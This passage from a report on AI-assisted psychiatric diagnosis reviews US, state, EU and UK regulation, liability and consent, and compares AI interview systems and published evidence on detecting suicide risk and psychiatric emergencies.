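The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias to the condition on independent review, according to the law firm Cooley in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The agency reasons that people under time pressure rely more on a machine's suggestion. Another law firm, Covington, concludes in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulation.

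The exemption does not cover urgent alerts. The FDA treats software as a device if it analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts a professional. An alert for suicide risk would probably count too, even in a product whose other functions are exempt.

The statutory exemption covers only recommendations to healthcare professionals, so it excludes patient-facing software. The same list of possible disorders could therefore be exempt when software shows it to a clinician but count as a device function when software shows it to a patient. Under other policies, the FDA chooses not to enforce device requirements for some low-risk patient software, but it is unlikely to extend this to a program that tells patients they have major depression.

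An AI that interviews the patient and reports only to the clinician is harder to classify. The guidance gives no example of a chatbot that questions patients. A clinic that wants to use one should ask for a written statement of which functions the maker considers devices, which it doesn't, and why.

### What the FDA's advisers said about generative AI

On 6 November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI in mental health devices. The FDA had by then authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none used generative AI for a mental health condition, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). FDA staff gave examples of authorised diagnostic aids for ADHD and autism, but none for depression or anxiety. Kintsugi, which screens people's voices for depression and anxiety, told the meeting that it would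 soon apply for authorisation. A clinic should check any later claim of authorisation against the FDA's public device databases.

The FDA asked the committee to consider a hypothetical language model that a clinician would prescribe to provide therapy at home for adults with major depressive disorder. It then asked about a non-prescription version that would diagnose the disorder without a clinician, which the committee judged substantially riskier. Members said that an accurate diagnosis requires ruling out medical and other psychiatric conditions, assessing severity and detecting suicidality, and that current AI systems cannot do these things reliably. They wanted extensive randomised trials, close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, and a way for the system to stop or call in a human when it was uncertain. Agreement with clinicians is a difficult standard to apply, however, because clinicians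 often disagree with one another when diagnosing depression and anxiety.

Even for the prescription version, members of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee wanted a clinician to evaluate the patient fully first, including for substance use and metabolic conditions, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). They also wanted the patient and clinician to have a plan in case symptoms worsened. The committee only advises the FDA, and its questions did not cover an AI that drafts a diagnosis for a clinician to check. Its list of what a diagnosis requires still fairly describes what that clinician would have to verify.

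At the meeting, Dr Liran asked how regulators could stop companies from meeting a "human in the loop" requirement with too few staff. Chase Chick, chief executive of Gray Sky AI, answered that the rules must require enough licensed professionals for the number of users, and that licence holders should be accountable when they cannot keep up. The second proposal would make clinicians answerable for workloads that their employers often set.

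### Illinois and other states

Illinois restricts the AI interview itself, whatever its status under federal device law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025) took effect on 1 August 2025. Under its full text, *Public Act 104-0054*, a licensed professional may not allow AI to:

- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication;
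- generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans that the professional has not reviewed and approved;
- detect emotions or mental states.

The definition of therapeutic communication includes any interaction in a clinical or professional setting intended to diagnose a mental health concern. An Illinois psychologist or clinical social worker therefore apparently cannot use an AI diagnostic interviewer. Reviewing and approving the interview afterward would not make it lawful, because review and approval make AI-generated recommendations lawful but do not lift the ban on AI interacting directly with clients.

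The professional may delegate scheduling, billing and the preparation of client records, including therapy notes, to AI, but keeps full responsibility for everything it produces. If the AI's work involves recording or transcribing a session, the patient must first receive written notice of its use and specific purpose, and must consent. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $10,000.

Illinois law may permit second reading if the clinician conducts the interview, the patient agrees to a transcript and the AI proposes diagnoses for the clinician to accept or reject. This is uncertain because the act bars AI from detecting "mental states" but does not define the term. Under a broad definition, software that estimates the severity of depression from a transcript would be detecting a mental state.

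The act excludes physicians from its definition of a licensed professional, so its limits on delegation appear not to apply to psychiatrists. However, another clause forbids anyone to offer services that diagnose mental health conditions unless a licensed professional conducts them. Read literally, this clause would stop psychiatrists from practising, which the legislature cannot have intended. A psychiatric clinic should still take legal advice before treating the exclusion as permission to use an AI interviewer.

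Other states passed different laws in 2025. Nevada's Assembly Bill 406 also bars mental health providers from using AI to deliver care directly to patients, but permits administrative uses. Texas's Senate Bill 1188, by contrast, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they stay within the scope of their licence, review the records it creates and tell the patient. Utah's House Bill 452 regulates mental health chatbots mainly through disclosure and privacy rules. California's Assembly Bill 489 prohibits AI products from implying that they hold a healthcare licence. A remote service should check the current law, including any 2026 amendments, in every state where it has patients.

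### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU has no equivalent of the US exemption for recommendations that a clinician can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic decisions normally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. AI software that needs this assessment also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

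Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, remain alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For diagnosis, that authority ought to include contacting the patient, which the reviewers in the guardrailed AMIE study could not do.

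Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The August 2028 date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including medical devices. Until then, the Medical Device Regulation continues to apply without those duties.

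In Great Britain, software with a diagnostic purpose is generally a medical device under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Its class depends on its intended purpose and risk. Manufacturers can self-certify most class I devices, but devices in class IIa and above need an independent assessment. A referral form that only passes answers to a clinic may not be a device, but a tool that uses those answers to suggest a disorder is much more likely to be one. Limbic announced in 2023 that its referral chatbot, Limbic Access, had obtained class IIa certification. The clinician who assesses the patient must still make the diagnosis, because certification does not make the chatbot's suggestion a diagnosis.

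### Who is answerable for a wrong diagnosis

A patient may become manic after a clinician approves an AI's draft diagnosis of major depressive disorder and prescribes an antidepressant. In a negligence case, a court would ask whether a reasonably careful clinician would have checked for past hypomania first. The AI's failure to ask about it would not excuse the clinician. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents US medical licensing boards, advised in 2024 that physicians remain responsible for their use of AI and must apply their own judgement to its output. Britain's General Medical Council also holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with AI.

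It is not yet settled how far the developer or clinic shares that responsibility. At the FDA meeting, Dr Clarkson asked whether it would lie with developers, clinicians or patients. Nicholas Jacobson of the Therabot trial thought developers should bear most of it when a tool directly causes harm. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily said that those who deploy a system are usually liable at present, because technology companies have no malpractice framework. He suggested indemnification, in which one party agrees to cover another's losses. A clinic can negotiate such a clause before it signs a contract.

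Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen worried that companies might use FDA authorisation to defend themselves against claims by injured patients. US case law gives some support to this concern, depending on the type of authorisation. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked many state-law claims over devices that had passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had refused similar protection for a device cleared as substantially equivalent to an existing one.

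The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It should make claims against the makers of defective AI easier, but it does not prevent a patient from suing the clinician as well.

It is also unclear how courts will treat a clinician who overrules an AI diagnosis that later proves correct, or one whose employer allows only two minutes for each review. Clinicians can protect themselves and help their patients by recording what they checked, what they asked the patient and why they accepted or changed the AI's draft. The clinic should also keep that draft, since the final diagnosis alone cannot show whether the clinician exercised any judgement.

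### Consent and disclosure

In its 2025 ethical guidance on AI, the American Psychological Association advises psychologists to tell patients how they use AI, obtain informed consent and keep responsibility for the final decision. At the FDA meeting, Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association called for transparency, human oversight and standard labels. The committee wanted labels to make clear that the user is talking to an AI, what the AI is for and how it handles personal data.

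California's Assembly Bill 3030 requires AI-generated messages to patients about clinical matters to include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human, but it exempts messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed. A California clinic using asynchronous sign-off might therefore not have to label the final message under that law. It would still have good reason to tell patients about the AI interview before they begin, because what they disclose may depend on who will read it.

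Illinois's definition of consent is a sensible minimum elsewhere too. Under it, the patient agrees in writing to a specific use of AI, separately from any general terms of service, and can withdraw that agreement. Before she starts, Ms Keller should know that an AI will ask the questions, which clinician will read her answers and when, and whether anyone is watching as she types. She should also know where to get help in an emergency and how to see a clinician instead.

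### One system described in two ways

Suppose a company sells a language model that suggests psychiatric diagnoses based on a patient's medical record and typed answers to a fixed questionnaire. The company could offer the same model in the United States in either of these forms.

| | Probably exempt | Regulated as a device |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | To help a clinician consider possible diagnoses at a routine appointment | To diagnose depression and anxiety |
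| Who receives the output | The clinician only | The patient |
| Output for Ms Keller | Major depressive disorder, generalised anxiety disorder and bipolar II disorder, in ranked order, with past hypomania marked "unassessed" | "You have major depressive disorder" |
| Basis shown | Her answers beside the diagnostic criteria, missing information, and a plain account of the model's data and test results | A confidence score |
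| Clinician's part | Interviews her and makes the diagnosis | None |

The company cannot secure the exemption through a disclaimer alone, because the FDA can also consider how the company promotes the product. Promising buyers that clinicians no longer need to interview patients would undermine the first description. The company would also lose the exemption if it still gave the ranking to the clinician but withheld the basis for it.

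The exemption would not make the system lawful everywhere. If the company replaced the fixed questionnaire with an AI interview, an Illinois psychologist would apparently break state law by using it, even if she re-interviewed every patient herself. In the EU, the model would normally need certification as a medical device under either description.

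## Conducting the AI interview

The choice between a fixed questionnaire and an AI interviewer can affect whether a system is lawful in Illinois. It also determines what the supervising clinician has to check. The clinician already knows what a fixed questionnaire asks, but has to read the transcript to find out what the patient was asked when an AI makes up its own questions. Some systems fall between the two, wording questions freely but following a set route through the diagnostic criteria.

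| Design | Coverage | Flexibility | Ease of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questionnaire | Every listed question, every time, and nothing else | None, even if the patient misunderstands a question | Easiest: the clinician reads a page of answers and scores |
| Interview tree or decision path | Every topic on the patient's route through the tree | Can rephrase, explain and ask for detail, but cannot leave the route | Moderate: the clinician approves the tree once, then checks how the program interpreted each patient's answers |
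| Free-form interview | Varies from patient to patient | Can pursue an unexpected remark or change direction | Hardest: the clinician has to search each transcript for missing topics |

### Fixed questionnaires

A questionnaire chatbot shows the patient each question in its published wording and records one of the permitted answers. It then adds up the score, compares it with a cut-off and sends the result to the clinician, none of which requires a language model. The program makes no clinical judgement, so most errors come from the choice of questionnaires or from the patient's answers.

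*Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health* (Sikström, Boehme and colleagues, 2025) used cut-offs of 10 on the PHQ-9, 10 on the GAD-7 and 7 on the Mood Disorder Questionnaire, which consists mainly of yes-or-no questions about past periods of high mood and energy. A clinic might adopt the same cut-offs. Ms Keller scored 16 on the PHQ-9 and 14 on the GAD-7, both above the cut-off.

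Adding the Mood Disorder Questionnaire would help to uncover Ms Keller's good week, because its questions cover specific experiences she would probably recognise, such as needing less sleep or talking faster than usual. But she might answer yes to only five questions, which would put her below the cut-off. A clinician who saw only "negative" would miss what she had disclosed, so the chatbot should pass on the individual answers as well as the scores.

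### Interviews that follow a diagnostic tree

*MAGI* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turns the structured MINI interview into a conversation run by four programs. The first selects the next question from the MINI's decision tree and keeps the conversation on the tree even if the patient changes the subject. The second words the question to suit the patient, so someone who has mentioned hobbies might be asked whether they still enjoy them. The third determines whether the reply meets the criterion and asks for clarification if the reply is ambiguous. After five unproductive turns, it makes the patient choose between two options. The fourth counts the symptoms, checks durations and exclusions, and links each conclusion to the patient's words.

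Three of the paper's authors work for the company Lingxin AI. The paper reports results for 1,002 interview sessions collected through university mental health services. It describes the participants as real but also says that ethical constraints led the team to start with simulated ones, so it is unclear how much of the evidence comes from people. Two licensed psychologists supplied the reference diagnoses.

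With the best-performing language model, MAGI's method agreed with the psychologists about depression in 96% of sessions. However, most participants were not depressed, and a program that diagnosed no one with depression would have scored over 90%. The F1 score for participants with the disorder, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1, is more informative. It was 0.64 for depression and 0.95 for generalised anxiety disorder. The published figures imply that the program correctly identified about 38 depressed participants and made about 43 errors, counting both missed cases and false alarms.

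Splitting the interview among several programs, as MAGI does, made only a small difference to its quality. Experts rated MAGI's completeness at 3.50 out of 5, compared with 3.37 for a single language model that followed the MINI's tree.

*WiseMind* (Wu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) bases its interview on the decision paths of DSM-5, encoded as a graph. Each point on the graph holds a diagnostic criterion and the rules for moving on. One program classifies the patient's reply as meeting the criterion, not meeting it, needing more detail, or contradicting an earlier answer, and then picks the next point. A second program turns that choice into a sympathetic question. The first program took about 30 seconds per turn and the second about 20, which could make the conversation slow.

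WiseMind's reported accuracy of 85.6% comes only from 1,206 simulated conversations, although the paper's abstract says it also covers 180 sessions with real users. In those sessions, six evaluators with backgrounds in computing and human-computer interaction retold the stories of invented patients in their own words. They then rated the system for helpfulness and empathy, so the sessions provide no evidence of diagnostic accuracy in patients.

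The simulations also suited the system because Wu and colleagues generated the 192 patient profiles from the same diagnoses that form the endpoints of WiseMind's graph, so every patient had a diagnosis the system could reach. Accuracy was 87.5% for depression, 93.3% for bipolar disorder and 76.0% for anxiety. The paper compares the overall result with 86% for human clinicians, a figure taken from earlier publications rather than from clinicians who interviewed the same simulated patients.

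The most useful results for a supervisor come from tests in which Wu and colleagues removed parts of the system. Accuracy fell to 38.6% without the graph, 49.8% without the check for contradictions and 55.5% without the option to ask for more detail. The interviewer therefore had to clarify vague answers and notice inconsistent ones, as well as follow the right route.

Neither ability would necessarily help with Ms Keller. WiseMind's path for depressed mood includes a check for past manic or hypomanic episodes. If the program asks whether she has ever had one, she will say no. That answer is clear and consistent with everything else she has said, so nothing would prompt the program to ask again. It would probably find the good week if it asked about days when she slept very little and still had plenty of energy.

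MAGI could also detect mania or hypomania, since the MINI covers both. But Bi and colleagues tested only the modules for depression, generalised anxiety, social anxiety and suicide risk. If a clinic installed only those four, the system would never ask about hypomania, even though it could not skip a question about sleep or appetite.

### Open questions first, then criteria

Clinicians in Sweden and elsewhere in Europe already use TalkToAlba, a platform that offers an AI interview combining an open conversation with a structured check. Sikström and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to begin with open questions, form a preliminary diagnosis, and then go through the DSM-5 criteria for it one at a time. In a final stage, which participants did not see, the AI estimated the likelihood of each of nine disorders. This is not an independent evaluation, because anyone who wants to use the interview needs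 the first author's permission.

Starting with a hypothesis makes the interview efficient, but it can narrow the questions too soon. Ms Keller's opening answers would point to depression, and her good week would come up in the second stage only if the program checked the exclusions for major depressive disorder as well as the nine symptoms.

The study recruited 303 participants through Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, including 248 who reported a mental disorder and 55 healthy controls. After correction for multiple comparisons, the AI's agreement with the reported diagnoses did not differ significantly from that of standard rating scales for any of the nine disorders. This does not show that the two methods are equally accurate, particularly since most of the disorders were each reported by only 32 to 57 participants. The AI separated the disorders more clearly, with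 an average correlation of 0.25 between its estimates for different disorders, compared with 0.43 for the rating scales.

The reference standard was weak because no clinician assessed the participants for the study. Sikström and colleagues relied on participants' reports that a clinician had diagnosed them and that the diagnosis was still current. Participants may have misremembered what they were told, and the original clinician may have been wrong. The DSM-5 field trials suggest that misdiagnosis is common for depression and generalised anxiety. Many participants also had several diagnoses, with 193 reporting major depressive disorder and 186 reporting generalised anxiety disorder.

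Participants also knew their diagnoses and could mention them to the AI, an advantage it would not have with a new patient. The standard could also count against the AI. If Ms Keller had taken part after a doctor diagnosed only depression, the study would have counted the AI's discovery of her hypomania as an error.

### Free-form interviews

A free-form interviewer can learn its technique from examples or work from instructions. EmoScan, described in *Enhanced Large Language Models for Effective Screening of Depression and Anxiety* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), learned from 1,157 synthetic interviews, only 144 of which represented people with depressive or anxiety disorders. Its F1 score for detecting these disorders was 0.75, and it fell to 0.67 on an outside set of conversations that paid volunteers had acted out. GPT-4 played the patient in tests of EmoScan's interviewing, so its performance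 with real patients is unknown.

PsyCIDRA takes the second approach. Mohammadi and colleagues gave its interviewer, PsyCIRA, general instructions and three kinds of help:

- A private notepad holds the evidence so far, the topics covered, unresolved issues, provisional hypotheses and a plan for the next one to three questions.
- A catalogue of 60 "skills" offers expert advice for recurring situations. For a guarded patient, for example, it recommends shorter questions and respect for a refusal.
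- A lookup tool retrieves ICD-11's description of a disorder, including how to tell it apart from related conditions.

The interview lasts at most 16 exchanges and stops early if the program detects acute danger. A separate diagnostic program, PsyDARA, then reads the transcript. It has no access to the notepad, so a reviewer can check its conclusions against the same text it used. PsyDARA can look up disorders in ICD-11. Its report may contain no diagnosis.

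The interviewer decides when to use its tools. In 49 interviews with human volunteers, it updated the notepad in 96% of cases but consulted ICD-11 on a specific disorder in only 47%. In the main test with simulated patients, it did so in 89% of cases. A supervisor should therefore not assume that the questions followed ICD-11's requirements.

### How PsyCIDRA performed

The main simulated test used 81 cases that the developers had set aside. They based each simulated patient on a real clinical record with a psychiatrist's ICD-11 diagnosis, and counted an answer as correct only if PsyCIDRA's first choice had exactly the same code. PsyCIDRA got 60.5% right. The comparison system, "direct prompting", used the same language model with plainer instructions and no added tools, and got 51.9% right. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.0 percentage points in favour of direct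 prompting to 18.9 in favour of PsyCIDRA, so chance could explain the difference. PsyCIDRA identified the right broad group of disorders in 61 cases and direct prompting in 60.

Better interviewing accounted for most of the improvement, at least in an earlier test on 53 simulated cases that the team used during development. Another language model generated the patients' answers. Direct prompting for both the interview and the diagnosis produced 39 correct first choices. Replacing only the interviewer raised the number to 44, while replacing only the diagnostic program raised it to 40.

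Mohammadi and colleagues found a different pattern when they analysed text interviews in Persian with 101 adult volunteers in Iran. PsyCIRA interviewed 49 of them, and the direct-prompting interviewer interviewed the other 52. Two psychologists read each transcript and decided whether it supported any diagnostic hypothesis. They initially disagreed on 21 transcripts and settled these by discussion. PsyCIRA's decision on whether to offer a hypothesis matched the psychologists' final decision in 79.6% of its interviews, compared with 65.4% for direct prompting. The confidence interval for this difference again includes zero.

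The researchers obtained a firmer result by running both diagnostic programs on all 101 transcripts. PsyDARA matched the psychologists on 81 transcripts and direct prompting matched them on 70, a difference of 10.9 percentage points (interval 3.9 to 18.0). PsyDARA did better mainly because it more often proposed no disorder when the psychologists proposed none, but it still proposed one in 19 of those 58 cases. Among the 65 participants who said that no professional had ever suggested a diagnosis, PsyDARA proposed a disorder for 34, while the psychologists did so for 21. A clinic using it would need to guard against unnecessary diagnoses as well as missed ones.

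The psychologists also rated the quality of the interviews. They scored PsyCIRA higher than direct prompting for rapport (4.03 against 3.81 out of 5) and conversational flow (4.01 against 3.70), but slightly lower for diagnostic inquiry (3.53 against 3.68), which covered symptoms, their effect on daily life, their timing, alternative diagnoses and medical causes. The two psychologists differed on how well PsyCIRA ruled out medical and biological causes, giving it average scores of 3.82 and 2.27. A supervisor should therefore not treat a warm, fluent transcript as evidence that the interview was thorough.

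The diagnostic program sometimes failed to use history that the interview had probably obtained. The psychologists identified recurrent depression, which requires an earlier episode, in three transcripts, but PsyDARA listed it for only one. Three cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show why a clinician should check past episodes separately.

The study does not show how well PsyCIDRA detects hypomania in people, because the psychologists did not choose bipolar disorder as the main diagnosis for any of the 43 transcripts that supported a diagnosis. The most common main diagnosis, in 17 transcripts, was adjustment disorder, a troubled reaction to a stressful event.

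A free-form interviewer might do better than a questionnaire with Ms Keller if she happened to say she "used to have so much energy", because it could ask what she meant. If she never brought it up, the program would have to ask about hypomania unprompted, within 16 exchanges that also had to cover her mood, worry, sleep and work. Two patients with identical histories could therefore have quite different interviews.

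### What to settle before the first interview

A supervising clinician cannot predict every turn of a conversation, but can decide what every interview must establish. For a first assessment of depression or anxiety, the required topics should include:

- past periods of unusually high mood or energy;
- hallucinations, delusions and other signs of psychosis;
- alcohol, drugs, medication and physical illness;
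- earlier episodes and treatment;
- when the low mood and the worry each began;
- the effect on work, relationships and daily life;
- thoughts of suicide or of harming others.

The clinician should also approve the wording of the most important questions and replace terms such as "manic" with plain descriptions. A free-form system can hold its open conversation first and then ask these questions in a fixed form. None of the studies tested exactly this combination, but it would make up for the uneven coverage of free-form interviews while still letting the system follow a patient's story. The transcript should come with a list showing, for each item, whether the patient confirmed it, denied it, gave an unclear answer, declined to answer or was never asked.

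When the interview stops should depend mainly on whether those topics have been covered. A limit on length is reasonable, since long interviews tire patients. When Mohammadi and colleagues raised PsyCIDRA's limit from 16 to 24 exchanges, its first choice was still correct in 44 of 53 simulated cases. But if an interview reaches its limit before covering a required topic, the program should report the gap and the clinician should fill it. Patients must be able to skip a question or end the interview at any time.

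MAGI's rule of offering two options after five unproductive turns is a poor fit for questions that a patient may be unable to answer. Ms Keller might not know whether her good week was unusual enough to count. Making her choose would turn useful doubt into a misleading yes or no. Recording her answer as "unclear" would be better, because the clinician would then know what to ask about.

The AI must also be able to offer no diagnosis. The psychologists in the PsyCIDRA study gave no diagnosis to more than half of the volunteers, and a system that always had to name a disorder would have been wrong by their standard in all of those cases. The clinic should require the program to explain why it offers no diagnosis, because an empty result from PsyCIDRA can mean either that the interview gathered too little evidence or that the patient's account did not meet the criteria for a disorder. Someone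 has to ask more questions if the evidence is insufficient. A patient who does not meet the criteria may still be in distress, so the clinician has to decide whether that patient needs help.

The clinician should decide what the AI may tell the patient during the interview. In one of MAGI's sample messages, the program tells a participant that their constant worry about work "aligns with what we call generalized anxiety". A patient could easily take this as a diagnosis even though no clinician has reviewed it, and it might influence their later answers. The AI can explain what a question means without suggesting which disorder the patient has.

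The consent form for PsyCIDRA's volunteers stated that the interviewer was an AI, not a therapist or physician, and that the conversation might cause discomfort. Of the 80 who answered questions about both comfort and distress, 15 agreed that the interview had increased their distress. Eleven of those 15 also said they had felt comfortable discussing personal topics, so a clinic should ask about distress directly instead of inferring it from general satisfaction. The clinic should also tell patients at the start that the interview will cover unusually good periods as well as bad ones, because both can affect the diagnosis. That would give Ms Keller a reason to mention a good week that she has never thought of as a symptom.

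## Responding to suicide risk and other urgent disclosures

Thoughts of suicide differ from the other required topics because the patient's answer may call for a response within minutes. Suppose a patient tells an AI interviewer late on a Friday night that he has been saving up tablets and plans to take them before morning. Under asynchronous sign-off, a clinician might not read this until Monday, when even a correct draft diagnosis could be too late to help him.

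Emergencies also come up in other kinds of medical history taking, but a clinic can often divert those patients beforehand, as triage staff did in the AMIE clinic study. This is harder in psychiatric intake because the interview may be the first time anyone has asked the patient about suicide. A service that gives every patient the PHQ-9 will routinely receive urgent answers. Clinicians also usually have to infer psychiatric urgency from reported thoughts, changes in functioning and context, whereas general medicine can often use vital signs and laboratory results (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*).

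### From the question to the clinician's call

The service should settle each of these steps before the first interview.

1. The program asks every patient directly. Patients often discuss physical problems and leave out suicidal thoughts unless someone asks, according to *Which PHQ-9 Items Can Effectively Screen for Suicide?* The PHQ-9's ninth question (item 9) asks how often, over the past two weeks, the patient has had "thoughts that you would be better off dead or of hurting yourself". That wording combines a passive wish to be dead with self-harm, so any answer above "not at all" should lead to fixed questions about intent, plans, access to means and recent attempts. *Asynchronous Versus Synchronous Screening for Depression and Suicidality* likewise describes item 9 as of limited use for judging suicide risk without a validated risk assessment and a proper clinical response.
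2. Either the item 9 score or the patient's free text can trigger an alert. A simple rule can read the score without a language model. Free text needs a program that recognises danger in ordinary sentences, and it can catch a patient who ticks "not at all" but writes that the children would manage better without him.
3. The program stops the diagnostic interview and drafts no diagnosis. It confirms the patient's telephone number and present location, which the service should have collected at the start.
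4. The patient sees a fixed message that a clinician has approved. It gives the emergency number and a crisis line, and says truthfully when someone will call. A message that a language model composed on the spot might promise help that nobody has arranged.
5. The alert reaches a named clinician on duty by telephone or pager, along with the patient's own words. If that clinician does not acknowledge it within a few minutes, it goes to a named deputy.
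6. The clinician has a deadline. A patient who describes intent, a plan or a recent attempt should get a call within about 15 minutes, and anyone else who reports suicidal thoughts should get one the same day. Those limits are a matter of judgement, though Mo's general practitioners already work to a 15-minute one.
7. If the patient does not answer, the clinician follows a written plan: call again, try the emergency contact, then ask the emergency services to check on the patient. The consent form should explain this beforehand.
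8. The record shows when the patient made the disclosure, when the alert went out, who acknowledged it, when they reached the patient and what they decided.

### Existing designs

Three systems from earlier sections handle danger in different ways.

| | What happens for the patient | Who learns of the danger | The human response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limbic Access | The chatbot directs the patient to emergency services at once | The talking-therapy service receives a "crisis alert" | The service has to organise it |
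| PsyCIDRA | The interview stops and a fixed message refers the patient to human or emergency help | The platform flags the session for human review | The study's records contain no response times or completed follow-up |
| Live monitoring in the AMIE clinic study | A physician can interrupt the conversation | The physician is already watching | Immediate |

The description of Limbic Access comes from *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026), which has authors from the company that sells the tool. The study surveyed clinicians about their wellbeing and workload, so it does not show whether the crisis alert is fast or accurate. A clinic that buys such a product still has to decide who receives alerts overnight.

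PsyCIDRA's safety stop covers self-harm, harm to others and acute medical danger. The human study recorded six stops across both versions of the interviewer, three requested by participants and three started by the program. Mohammadi and colleagues did not ask participants for names, email addresses or telephone numbers at registration. This protected their privacy, but a reviewer who saw a flag might have had no way to reach the person. Expert reviewers raised concerns about crisis handling in two of PsyCIRA's 49 interviews, but agreed on only one.

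### How well chatbots recognise psychiatric emergencies

Weilnhammer and colleagues tested 15 general-purpose chatbots on 112 psychiatric cases. Two psychiatrists chose 28 combinations of a condition and a danger, such as depression with a risk to dependants. For each combination, a language model wrote one case at each of four levels of urgency: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate emergency care. One of the psychiatrists checked all the cases. A second language model then turned each case into a message from the patient or someone close to them. The messages had a median length of 564 words and were meant to contain every fact that affected the urgency. Each chatbot read one message per case and picked a level of urgency, but could not ask questions.

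In 415 trials with emergency cases, the chatbots chose too low a triage level in 23 (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), each time recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Seven chatbots missed none of their 28 emergencies, while Qwen3-235B missed eight and Llama 4 Maverick six. A chatbot that missed none of 28 could still have a true miss rate of about 12%. Newer models were not reliably safer. In four comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same family, recognition of emergencies improved in two, stayed the same in one and worsened in one.

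None of the 23 misses involved a case where suicide was the main danger. The chatbots most often missed a patient with severe panic who had eaten and drunk too little for five days, was badly short of sleep and could not stay safe without supervision. Seven of the 15 chatbots judged that this patient could wait a day or two, often because the patient had no suicide plan, psychosis or obvious medical collapse. One chatbot made the same mistake about a depressed single parent who could no longer feed or supervise three young children.

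A service that treats only suicidal thoughts as urgent would repeat these errors. Its triggers should also include being unable to eat, drink or stay safe, danger to children or other dependants, threats of violence, psychosis, mania that is causing serious harm, and confusion or withdrawal from drugs or alcohol. As with AMIE, the AI's confidence does not indicate which cases need a human, since the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 cases they missed.

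Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 were over-triage, meaning they rated a case as more urgent than it was. The chatbots overestimated the urgency of 80% of the cases that needed assessment within a week and 54% of the routine cases. Those that missed the fewest emergencies tended to over-triage the most. Grow Therapy's AI coach had a similar fault.

Some of this over-triage may reflect uncertainty about the right answer. Weilnhammer and colleagues had 50 clinicians rate the cases, and two clinicians chose the same level for a case only 63% of the time on average. They identified one of the 50 as a psychiatrist but had no clear specialty for 38. When at least three-quarters of the clinicians called a case an emergency, the chatbots under-triaged it in 8.1% of trials. Microsoft, which makes consumer health chatbots, paid for these ratings and employs two of the study's authors.

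Written cases omit the hardest part of an interview, getting the patient to reveal the danger. A real patient may type two lines, leave out the tablets, or mention them only after a well-judged question. Weilnhammer and colleagues did not test whether the chatbots would notice missing information, ask about it or change their assessment as a patient got worse. They also tested the underlying models rather than finished products, which may have additional safety software.

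They cite a test on general medical cases in which OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool, under-triaged 25% of emergencies when it had only the symptoms and none when it also had objective clinical data. A psychiatric interview by text usually supplies only symptoms, so the 5.5% figure is probably optimistic for an AI that has to question the patient to get the facts.

### Patients who say no

Answers to item 9 help predict later suicide attempts. Simon, Rutter and colleagues (2013), in *Do PHQ Depression Questionnaires Completed During Outpatient Visits Predict Subsequent Suicide Attempt*, linked outpatients' answers to their later medical records. Over the following year, 0.4% of those who answered "not at all" attempted suicide, compared with 4% of those who answered "nearly every day" (Psychiatric News, 2013). The risk was low immediately after the questionnaire, rose over several days and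 kept growing for months. The treating clinicians could see the answers, so their care may have prevented some attempts and made item 9 look less predictive than it is.

Even if patients who report thoughts of death or self-harm nearly every day have ten times the risk of those who report none, most attempts can still occur in the second group because it is much larger. For example, if 10,000 outpatients answered "not at all" and 500 answered "nearly every day" (invented numbers), attempt rates of 0.4% and 4% would produce 40 attempts in the first group and 20 in the second. In *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9*, 67.9% of the adolescents who attempted suicide within a year had reported no such thoughts on item 9.

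McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, combined 71 studies and found that expressed suicidal thoughts had a sensitivity of 41% and a specificity of 86% for later suicide. Sensitivity was 46% among current and former psychiatric patients but only 22% in other settings, such as primary care, where a patient like Ms Keller would be screened. Results varied widely between studies.

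The cohort studies behind these figures followed people for about nine years on average, so the figures do not measure how often an interview misses someone who is in danger that night. Some patients probably hid suicidal thoughts when first asked, while others had none until later, and the figures do not distinguish between the two groups.

A longer questionnaire may not solve the problem. McHugh and colleagues note that earlier reviews of suicide risk scales found similar accuracy among psychiatric patients. Questions about plans may be more useful than questions about thoughts alone. In four studies, the odds of later suicide were about 8.5 times as high for people who reported a plan as for those who did not. In studies that did not specify how serious the suicidal thoughts were, the ratio was about 3.2. These answers can help a clinician decide whom to call first, but they cannot establish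 that anyone is safe.

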